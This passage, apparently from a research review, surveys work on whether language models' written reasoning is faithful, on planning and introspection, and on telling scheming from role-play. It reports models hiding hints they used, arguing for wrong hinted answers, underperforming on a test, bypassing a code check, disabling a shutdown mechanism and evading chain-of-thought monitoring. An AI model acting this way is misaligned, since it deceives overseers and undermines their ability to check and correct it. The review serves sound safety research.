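| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 does not mean that 42% of R1's text was for show. The rate also ignores any constant gap, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were somewhat ahead of the monitor. R1's rate of 0.012 therefore shows that its text and internal answer developed at about the same pace, but not that the text disclosed everything.

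The result also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on R1's outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

A probe can also save computation by stopping the model once it has an answer. The paper's headline figures are up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. The savings depend on how confident the probe must be before it stops the model. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both settings kept 97% of the original performance.

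### Are written changes of mind genuine?

Reasoning models often write that they need to reconsider something. If they did this just as often when they were already certain, these passages would only be a matter of style. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These steps made up 2.0% of all steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU chains where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other chains.

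Written doubt is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. However, the claim in the paper's summary that such passages occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe is too strong for a difference of about two to one. The timing also varied between models and with the length of text the researchers examined around each shift. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often just after a large shift as at other times, but gpt-oss-120b tended to reconsider before the shift. A single "wait" is thus weak evidence of what has just happened inside the model.

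When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe had been over 90% confident in the final answer since the end of the question. On another question, about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. Stopping at that point would have kept the mistake, because the text and the probe didn't switch to another answer until step 38, when R1's text mentioned the difference between the versions.

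### Can later text still do some work?

The later text may have been useful even if the answer never changes, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer as it was. To find out whether checking works, one has to look at cases that contain a mistake.

*First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in a chain of reasoning with the final one in eight reasoning models. Over 90% of re-examinations confirmed the earlier answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the test, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. That is a small gain for so much text, but it still means 14 to 35 more correct answers per thousand problems.

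Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence at which a model settles. They cut each chain after every sentence i, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in it. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In this model, the boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens, depending on the test, but in Google's Gemma 4 it came after only 13% to 23%.

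The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems, adding or subtracting up to 5, and made the model answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. The 95% result supports this, but when the researchers altered half of the later numbers, only 72% of the answers stayed the same, even though everything up to the boundary was intact. The model evidently still uses the later text. It may copy its answer from a restatement near the end, or it may treat the altered numbers as a failed check. The experiment also covers only chains that helped, because the researchers excluded problems the model could solve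 without one.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early study that tested chains by cutting them short, points out that a chain can be faithful even when the model doesn't need it to reach its answer. For example, a model might work out internally that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital is Austin, and then write exactly that. Deleting the written reasoning would not change the answer, even though it accurately describes how the model got there.

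### What does a probe detect?

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Dalton trained probes to detect whether a column of an addition had a carry, and they worked well at nearly every layer. Dalton then tried to change the carry by copying in activations from a problem with the opposite carry. None of the 64 attempts produced the complete answer that the changed carry required. The model may not use the carry in the form that the probe detects, or the edits may have been in the wrong place.

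A probe for the final answer may also be detecting a word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They included only solutions that ended correctly but had not yet named the right candidate at that point. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, hardly better than the 18.6% for guessing.

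This problem probably does not explain the MMLU results in *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with written reasoning turned on, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Forced answers also agreed with the probe in the experiments by Boppana and colleagues. But the extra prompt used to force an answer gives the model a few more tokens in which to combine what it knows, so forced answers show that the model can answer at that point, but not that it has already decided.

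### Hints that models use without mentioning them

It is harder to detect when a chain of thought leaves out a cause of the model's answer, because researchers need to know the cause themselves, so they usually plant one. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time.

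In one example, Claude answered D to the original question but switched to C when the prompt included made-up metadata listing C as the answer, and its reasoning did not mention this hint. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. For a group of hints that included answers obtained through "unauthorized access", Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

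When Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, the model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued that the wrong answer was correct.

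These tests have to establish that the hint caused the change, and a single comparison may not be enough. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the right answer as a hint on problems they had first got wrong, and counted a case as unfaithful if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. But running the model once more without any hint solved 59% of these problems, so many of the switches could have been luck. Tests that use wrong hints should be less prone to this error, because a second attempt is less likely to give one particular wrong answer.

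The rates also vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, the highest. Three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

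A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user, though such a search can also count passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

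### Incomplete or misleading?

The rest of a chain can still be true when it doesn't mention a hint. A model could use the hint to choose between two options and also use the argument it writes down. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this idea by sampling many chains for each question. It argues that if the model sometimes mentions the hint, a chain that leaves it out may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

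One small Gemma model scored close to 0.9 with 16 samples on the hint about a professor, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking the answer. This suggests models can report a sentence of advice more readily than a visual pattern.

The result is less reassuring for someone who reads only one chain. If each chain mentions the hint with probability q, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

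1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

With q = 0.13, this is 0.89. So a model can score high over 16 samples even if it leaves out the hint in about seven of every eight chains.

### Saying no to both of two opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar fault using ordinary questions rather than artificial planted hints. They asked 15 chat and reasoning models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes".

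Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no, as it did in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these attempts, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places so far apart. Each argument seems plausible alone, but a model that consistently followed one would not use the other.

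Random mistakes can also produce contradictions, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model leans towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points across all questions of that type.
3. The question with lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against that leaning.

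GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Allowing Claude 64,000 tokens raised its rate slightly. It made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" instead of declining to answer for lack of information, as it had sometimes done with the smaller limit.

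The researchers think the models often lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it. As evidence, they report that models cited different release dates for the same film depending on the question, and that probes could partly detect the leaning before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and so which answer it reaches. In that case, the answer would depend on the written steps, but the text would still not reveal the wording's influence.

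The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they don't mean that 99.96% of Claude's reasoning chains were faithful. The test detects only influences that lead to contradictory answers, so a model that always followed a hidden hint to the correct answer would pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also among the models that usually failed to mention Anthropic's hints.

### Comparing the text with internal circuits

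Most of these tests examine only a model's outputs. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, published in May 2026, use attribution graphs to judge individual chains. Their method, CIE-Scorer, has five steps:

1. In each sentence, discard the tokens with the lowest entropy. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, and keep the ones whose replacement most changes the sentence and what follows.
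2. Build an attribution graph for the sentence using only those tokens.
3. Compress each graph into a list of numbers, and link the lists into an "internal" graph of the whole chain.
4. Build an "external" graph in the same way from the average activations at layer 15 for each sentence.
5. Match the two graphs as closely as possible and measure the remaining distance. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

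The distance combines differences in what the sentences represent with differences in how they are linked. The researchers trained the method on reasoning chains from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of this method, a language model that judges the text, and a test based on forced early answers.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language model as judge | Early answers |
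|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 52.9 | 35.2 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 61.1 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| Biology | 78.0 | 70.2 | 46.4 |

CIE-Scorer was the most accurate method on all four sets, but it was wrong on more than a fifth of the chains. Classifying chains by early answers was less accurate than classifying them at random on the first two sets. This fits the distinction between a step the answer does not depend on and a chain that misrepresents what caused the answer.

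The accuracy figures measure agreement with human labellers, who looked for visible signs, such as arguments that seemed to justify an answer already chosen, and could not see what the model had computed. The "external" graph also consists of activations, so the method compares two views of the model's internal state rather than that state with the written words. Discarding low-entropy tokens is risky because it can remove the digits from a mathematical chain. The method transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects, and Shen and colleagues tested it on only one small model.

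### When the model has to write its reasoning

Anthropic acknowledges that its hint experiments used questions that the models could answer without a chain of thought. The experiments therefore don't rule out a defence of written reasoning that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. If a model cannot do a calculation silently, it has to write the calculation down where a reader can see it, though the text may still leave out other parts of its reasoning.

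Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this in October 2026 on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could normally answer, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint stated the option, while a complex one gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. They measured

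Δ = share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share where it picks that option with no hint

For simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero in most models and was 0.05 for GPT-5.5. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, though its complex hints were of a different kind. Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but its output almost always disclosed this. Some of GPT-5.5's omissions may occur because OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning from users.

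The results support the defence, but a model may ignore a complex hint either because it cannot work the hint out or because it is less willing to follow a hint that it has to reason about openly. Dhoot and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and neither would show that the model was unable to hide its use of the hint.

They also measured how much each model needed its chain of thought to work out a hint, by subtracting its accuracy without a chain from its accuracy with one. For hints that required multiplying large numbers, the difference was 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5, but at most 0.12 for Opus 4.8. One model can therefore need to write out its steps for a task that another does mostly without writing. Even when models could have worked out the hint without writing, they usually wrote about it. For every combination of model and hint type, they followed a hint without mentioning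 it at most 30% of the time.

That openness may depend on training. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo 3 with simple hints at different stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model often found the right answer, identified the conflict with the hint, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often but was less likely to disclose it when it did. It tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own.

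Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. OpenAI bases its concern about evasion largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra's answers to the multi-step questions about cities and inventors suggest that it can also combine several facts without writing any reasoning. Astra may therefore not need a chain of thought for a task that GPT-5.5 could do only with one, and the only way to find out is to measure how much worse Astra does without it.

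## Does a model settle on what it will say before it writes it?

Some models select a rhyme word or a topic before they write it, and researchers can change the text by changing the stored choice. Other models produce rhymes with no sign of such a plan. Models can sometimes detect words that someone else put into their replies, but they miss many cases.

When a model settles on a claim matters for judging intent. "Intent" here means only a stored state that shapes later output, and doesn't imply desire or awareness. A false sentence is more likely to be intended if a stored state settled the false claim in advance and shaped the words leading up to it. If the model instead chose each word only as it reached it, nothing inside the model represented the false claim until the sentence was nearly complete.

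### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for an unwritten plan:

1. **Forward planning:** an internal state causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later on, beyond the next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the same state causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" in its activations when it reads "Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin" later. This would meet only the first condition, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

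The choice between "a" and "an" can show whether a model plans its next word. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on such sentences. The smallest always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When the researchers set the features for the planned noun to zero, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became more likely. These results show that the models planned the noun before writing the article, but the plan extended only one word past the article.

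### A rabbit at the end of the line

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas question in 2025 found a longer plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

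They then changed these features in three experiments:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", trying each position in the prompt in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and had the model write the whole line again. It wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to an animal.
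- They inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the inserted word.

The second experiment is the best evidence of backward planning, because the middle of the line changed along with its ending. The 70% measures how often an inserted plan takes effect, not how often Haiku plans on its own. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the method may have missed the features.

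### Looking ahead or looking back?

A model can also rhyme without a plan. If the first line ends in "fright", the model can write most of the second line freely, look back at "fright" near the end and choose "night". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for this in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did, although replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well.

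Those two models therefore had the rhyme available at the line break but did not rely on it there. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by adding the average difference between its activations for two rhymes. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and often the words leading up to the rhyme too. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but when steered towards a rhyme in "-ight" it wrote "bathed in a golden light". Steering at the line break had a strong effect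 only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a plan. That word is part of the prompt, so changing its activations is much like giving the model a different word to rhyme with. This would also affect a model that doesn't plan and only looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme. Another of their tests avoids this problem by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must already have been leading up to it.

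Hanna and Ameisen found less backward planning in Qwen3. Steering the rhyme features of the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The two studies might be compatible if models plan only a few words ahead. In some couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model activated a feature for "night" just before writing "in the night". A plan of that length would help a model restore a missing last word even if it had improvised most of the line.

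In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) inserted a rhyme word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. The word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the insertion did not change the rhyme at the end of that line. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme changed the ending in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin reads this as a limit on where rhyme planning occurs, not as a refutation of the Haiku result, since Haiku is a far larger model.

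Claude Opus 4.6, a recent large model, shows signs of the same behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a method that turns activations into readable text, and its readings for one couplet show the model planning to end on "rabbit". Like the output of a probe, these readings do not show that the model uses the plan.

### Settling on a topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a model commits to a whole topic. They gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. On every request, the post-trained version chose the same topic much more often than the base version did. This shows that the post-trained version's choice is predictable, but not that it makes the choice before the first token.

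To test whether the model chooses a topic before it writes, researchers gave it a request that left the topic open, then started its answer with a prefill on a topic of their own, such as "Haggis is". They compared the entropy of the text that followed with its entropy when the user had asked about haggis. The post-trained model was more uncertain after the open request, as one would expect if the prefill conflicted with a topic it had already chosen. The base model was less uncertain after the open request, so the post-trained model's extra uncertainty is unlikely to come only from having more left to decide.

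Post-trained models also continue their own text with unusual certainty. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. These texts differ in style and format too, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also measured five models' entropy on their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The difference was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion.

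Part of the effect comes from surprise, which is the surprisal S = −ln p of the token that actually came next. Its expected value is the entropy H. The researchers found that the entropy after the token, H′, roughly follows

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Suppose the entropy is 0.5 and the next token has a probability of 0.05. Its surprise is about 3.0, so the fraction on the right is 5, and the model becomes much less certain about what follows. The sensitivity a was similar for chat and web text, but β was strongly negative only in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the activations towards those for high surprise, entropy rose, so the model's internal representation of surprise affects its certainty.

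### Reporting a prefill

Llama 3.1 70B can also report a prefill when asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey instructed it to answer a question and then state whether the beginning of its answer had been a prefill. A transformer stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which attention uses later. The researchers replaced the keys and values for the user's question with those for a related question, leaving the visible text unchanged.

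In one version, the model freely answered "Think of a food" and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced the request's numbers with those from "Describe haggis", the model wrongly reported a prefill. This worked for all eight requests, though the overwriting had to start at different points. In the other version, the answer did begin with a prefill, and the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. After the researchers overwrote the question's numbers to match the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

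This explicit detection does not seem to use the surprise that affects entropy. The overwriting worked even when the researchers did it just before the model gave its verdict, after the model had already registered any surprise in the completed answer. When they split the effect of the overwriting into two parts, the part in the directions that represent entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. The model apparently compares its answer with what it stored at the question, and does so only when it has to report.

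It is less clear that the stored information is an intention. The overwritten numbers also represent the request, so the model may be comparing a request about haggis with an answer about pizza. That would explain the false report without any plan, but not why the model objected to "Haggis is" before the overwriting, since haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food". The model's expectation must have been narrower than the request, though it could have computed afterwards that haggis was an unlikely choice.

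### Disowning an inserted word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to directly plant an intention to say a particular word. Claude models read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

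Lindsey then used concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" at the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept made the model disown the word significantly less often. Lindsey also injected a pattern for some other word as a control, to rule out a general effect of injection. Adding the matching pattern after the prefill did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer depended on its activations before the word appeared. These results are consistent with the model checking the word against a stored intention, but it could also have estimated afresh how likely "bread" was, using activations that now contained the idea of bread.

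Detection is less reliable when the inserted text is plausible. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which each model's preference was stable. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

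When the inserted text was an earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference without reporting an insertion in 28% of cases. When the text was the start of its current answer, it reported the insertion but followed it anyway, also in 28% of cases. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models reported an insertion, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they followed it. A model that reports an insertion may therefore be reacting to the wording. In some longer transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags left by the testing software as evidence that the text was not its own.

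### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure.

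| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False reports without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute the correct answers to the injection, which makes a model more likely to mention the concept.

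Some of the reported detections may come from a general tendency to answer "yes". At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to report that a different model had received one. Even at a layer where this happened less, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so the tendency does not explain the whole effect.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more knowledge of the injected content in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. When the model was given a list of nine concepts, its late layers almost always favoured the right one if it was "programming", but never if it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this result does not distinguish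 recognising a concept from merely being more likely to produce it. The model's probability of reporting an injection also depended on the prompt, rising from 0.3% with a plain question to 39.9% after a text explaining how such detection might work. False reports rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

These results don't contradict the "bread" experiment, in which the model had to judge a particular word it could see. Lindsey also found that the two abilities depended on different layers. But the results are still a reason for caution when a model explains what it had in mind, because it may have noticed a mismatch and made up the rest.

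### A commitment is not a motive

The "rabbit" features in Haiku are an intent in the functional sense, because they determined the last word and shaped the words before it. They don't show why the model chose "rabbit". It may have combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of a carrot, or training may have linked "grab it" and "rabbit" directly. A plan can come from memory, since a model reciting a famous couplet might represent the last word before it starts the line.

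These plans also cover only one word, one rhyme or one topic, mostly within a single answer. A plan to mislead a user would have to represent what the user believes and keep affecting the model's choices as the conversation changed. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with documents and the output of other programs.

A model may have intent even if no plan is found at a line break, because it may store a plan elsewhere or write it in its chain of thought. A model's denial is also inconclusive, since Lindsey could change "it was an accident" to "I meant it" by altering earlier activations. A motive is a reason for the plan, so testing for a motive requires changing that reason. If Haiku still planned "rabbit" when the user asked for a second line that did not rhyme, the rhyme could not have been the reason.

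## How can an evaluation tell an intended act from a completed pattern or a mistake?

An evaluation can tell an intended act from a completed pattern or a mistake by changing the model's situation and checking which explanation predicts what it does next. A model that made a mistake should stop once it has the right facts. A model that is continuing a pattern should respond more to wording and to its own recent text. A model that intends a result should act differently when the act would no longer produce that result. Researchers have run such tests on real security incidents, and the results fit a mixture of explanations better than any single one.

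### Could role-play produce the same text?

AI safety researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Several well-known studies reported signs of scheming in simulated workplaces, where a model might blackmail an employee or disable an oversight mechanism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that these studies infer beliefs and goals from text that role-play could also produce.

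They compare the studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as evidence of real language, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

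A language model produces nothing until someone prompts it, so the researcher's scenario is always part of the cause of what it does. Many scenarios give the model a goal and then make a harmful act the easiest way to reach it. Human writing is full of people who lie and plot in such situations, and a model trained on it can continue the story. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who improvises convincingly as a gangster. An audience can't tell from the performance what the actor wants or how the actor will behave outside the play.

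They also think the cover story causes much of the alarm. A model instructed both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down may waver between the two, which looks like resistance to being turned off. A model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that dangerous. To count a false statement as deception, they require evidence that the model kept an accurate representation of the facts while making it, since it could otherwise be an error.

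An evaluation can grade a harmful act separately from the reasoning behind it, because the act matters whatever produced it. A deleted database is gone whether the model was scheming, confused or playing a part. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents (models that act through software tools), takes this approach. In one case, an agent bypassed a compulsory company procedure, giving efficiency as the reason and showing no sign of recognising that the choice might be improper. For five models, including GPT-5.5, harmful acts came with this kind of partial reasoning more often than with full awareness. A test that counted only acts with a clearly stated bad intention would have missed the acts with partial reasoning.

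Summerfield and colleagues accept that the capability to do harm is itself a risk, but they consider it a different order of risk from a tendency to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. How reassuring this is depends on how long the model keeps following an instruction.

The remedy also depends on the cause. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program faster, a filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough, but if it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter. This example comes from the post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which argues for investigating such actions after they happen.

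Another reply to the role-play objection is that models often state their plans in the chain of thought. Summerfield and colleagues call this suggestive but warn against reading it literally. The experiments with planted hints showed that a chain of thought can leave out what caused an answer, and a written plan could be part of the role-play.

### Testing rival explanations

The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It classes a bad action as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent. It also lists ten cases in which researchers found a more innocent explanation for alarming behaviour. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority over the maths.

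*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper from the same project, sets out a protocol with two steps:

1. Read the chain of thought and list rival explanations for the action.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts, edit the prompt or the environment, and run the model again to see which prediction holds.

The chain of thought is only a source of ideas in this protocol, so it does not have to be faithful. Since nobody knows the true cause, the researchers look for independent experiments that point to the same answer. They practised on six environments, which are simulated tasks where models do something that looks worrying, such as underperforming on a test, taking forbidden shortcuts or cheating to get a higher score.

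DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading documentation about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. The cause turned out to be confusion rather than an attempt to protect itself. The researchers found that R1 often took the documentation as an instruction to do badly. They suggest that because whatever a model finds in its environment during training usually matters for the task, it may learn to treat a surprising document as a request.

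Why Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut in one test remains partly unclear. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, which violated its instructions. It often noted in its reasoning that fixing them would be a lot of work. If effort was the reason, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised someone else to leave the errors alone, but it never did.

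These results are evidence that Kimi tends to avoid effort, but they don't show whether it knew that the user would object. To test this, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review, but Kimi was no more likely to do so after taking a shortcut. This is only weak evidence that Kimi didn't know the user would object, because a model that suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or was unwilling to cover up its shortcut would have behaved the same way.

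Prompt edits can also measure how much each motive contributes. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. Kimi raised concerns in the email in 65% of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance with routine content. Removing only the ethically troubling details reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several possible motives together reduced it to about 3%.

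Kimi gave many reasons at once. The ethical reason had the largest effect, but Kimi did not cite it most often. Kimi raised concerns in 88% of runs when the email was for the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Ethical concern alone should have produced more even rates.

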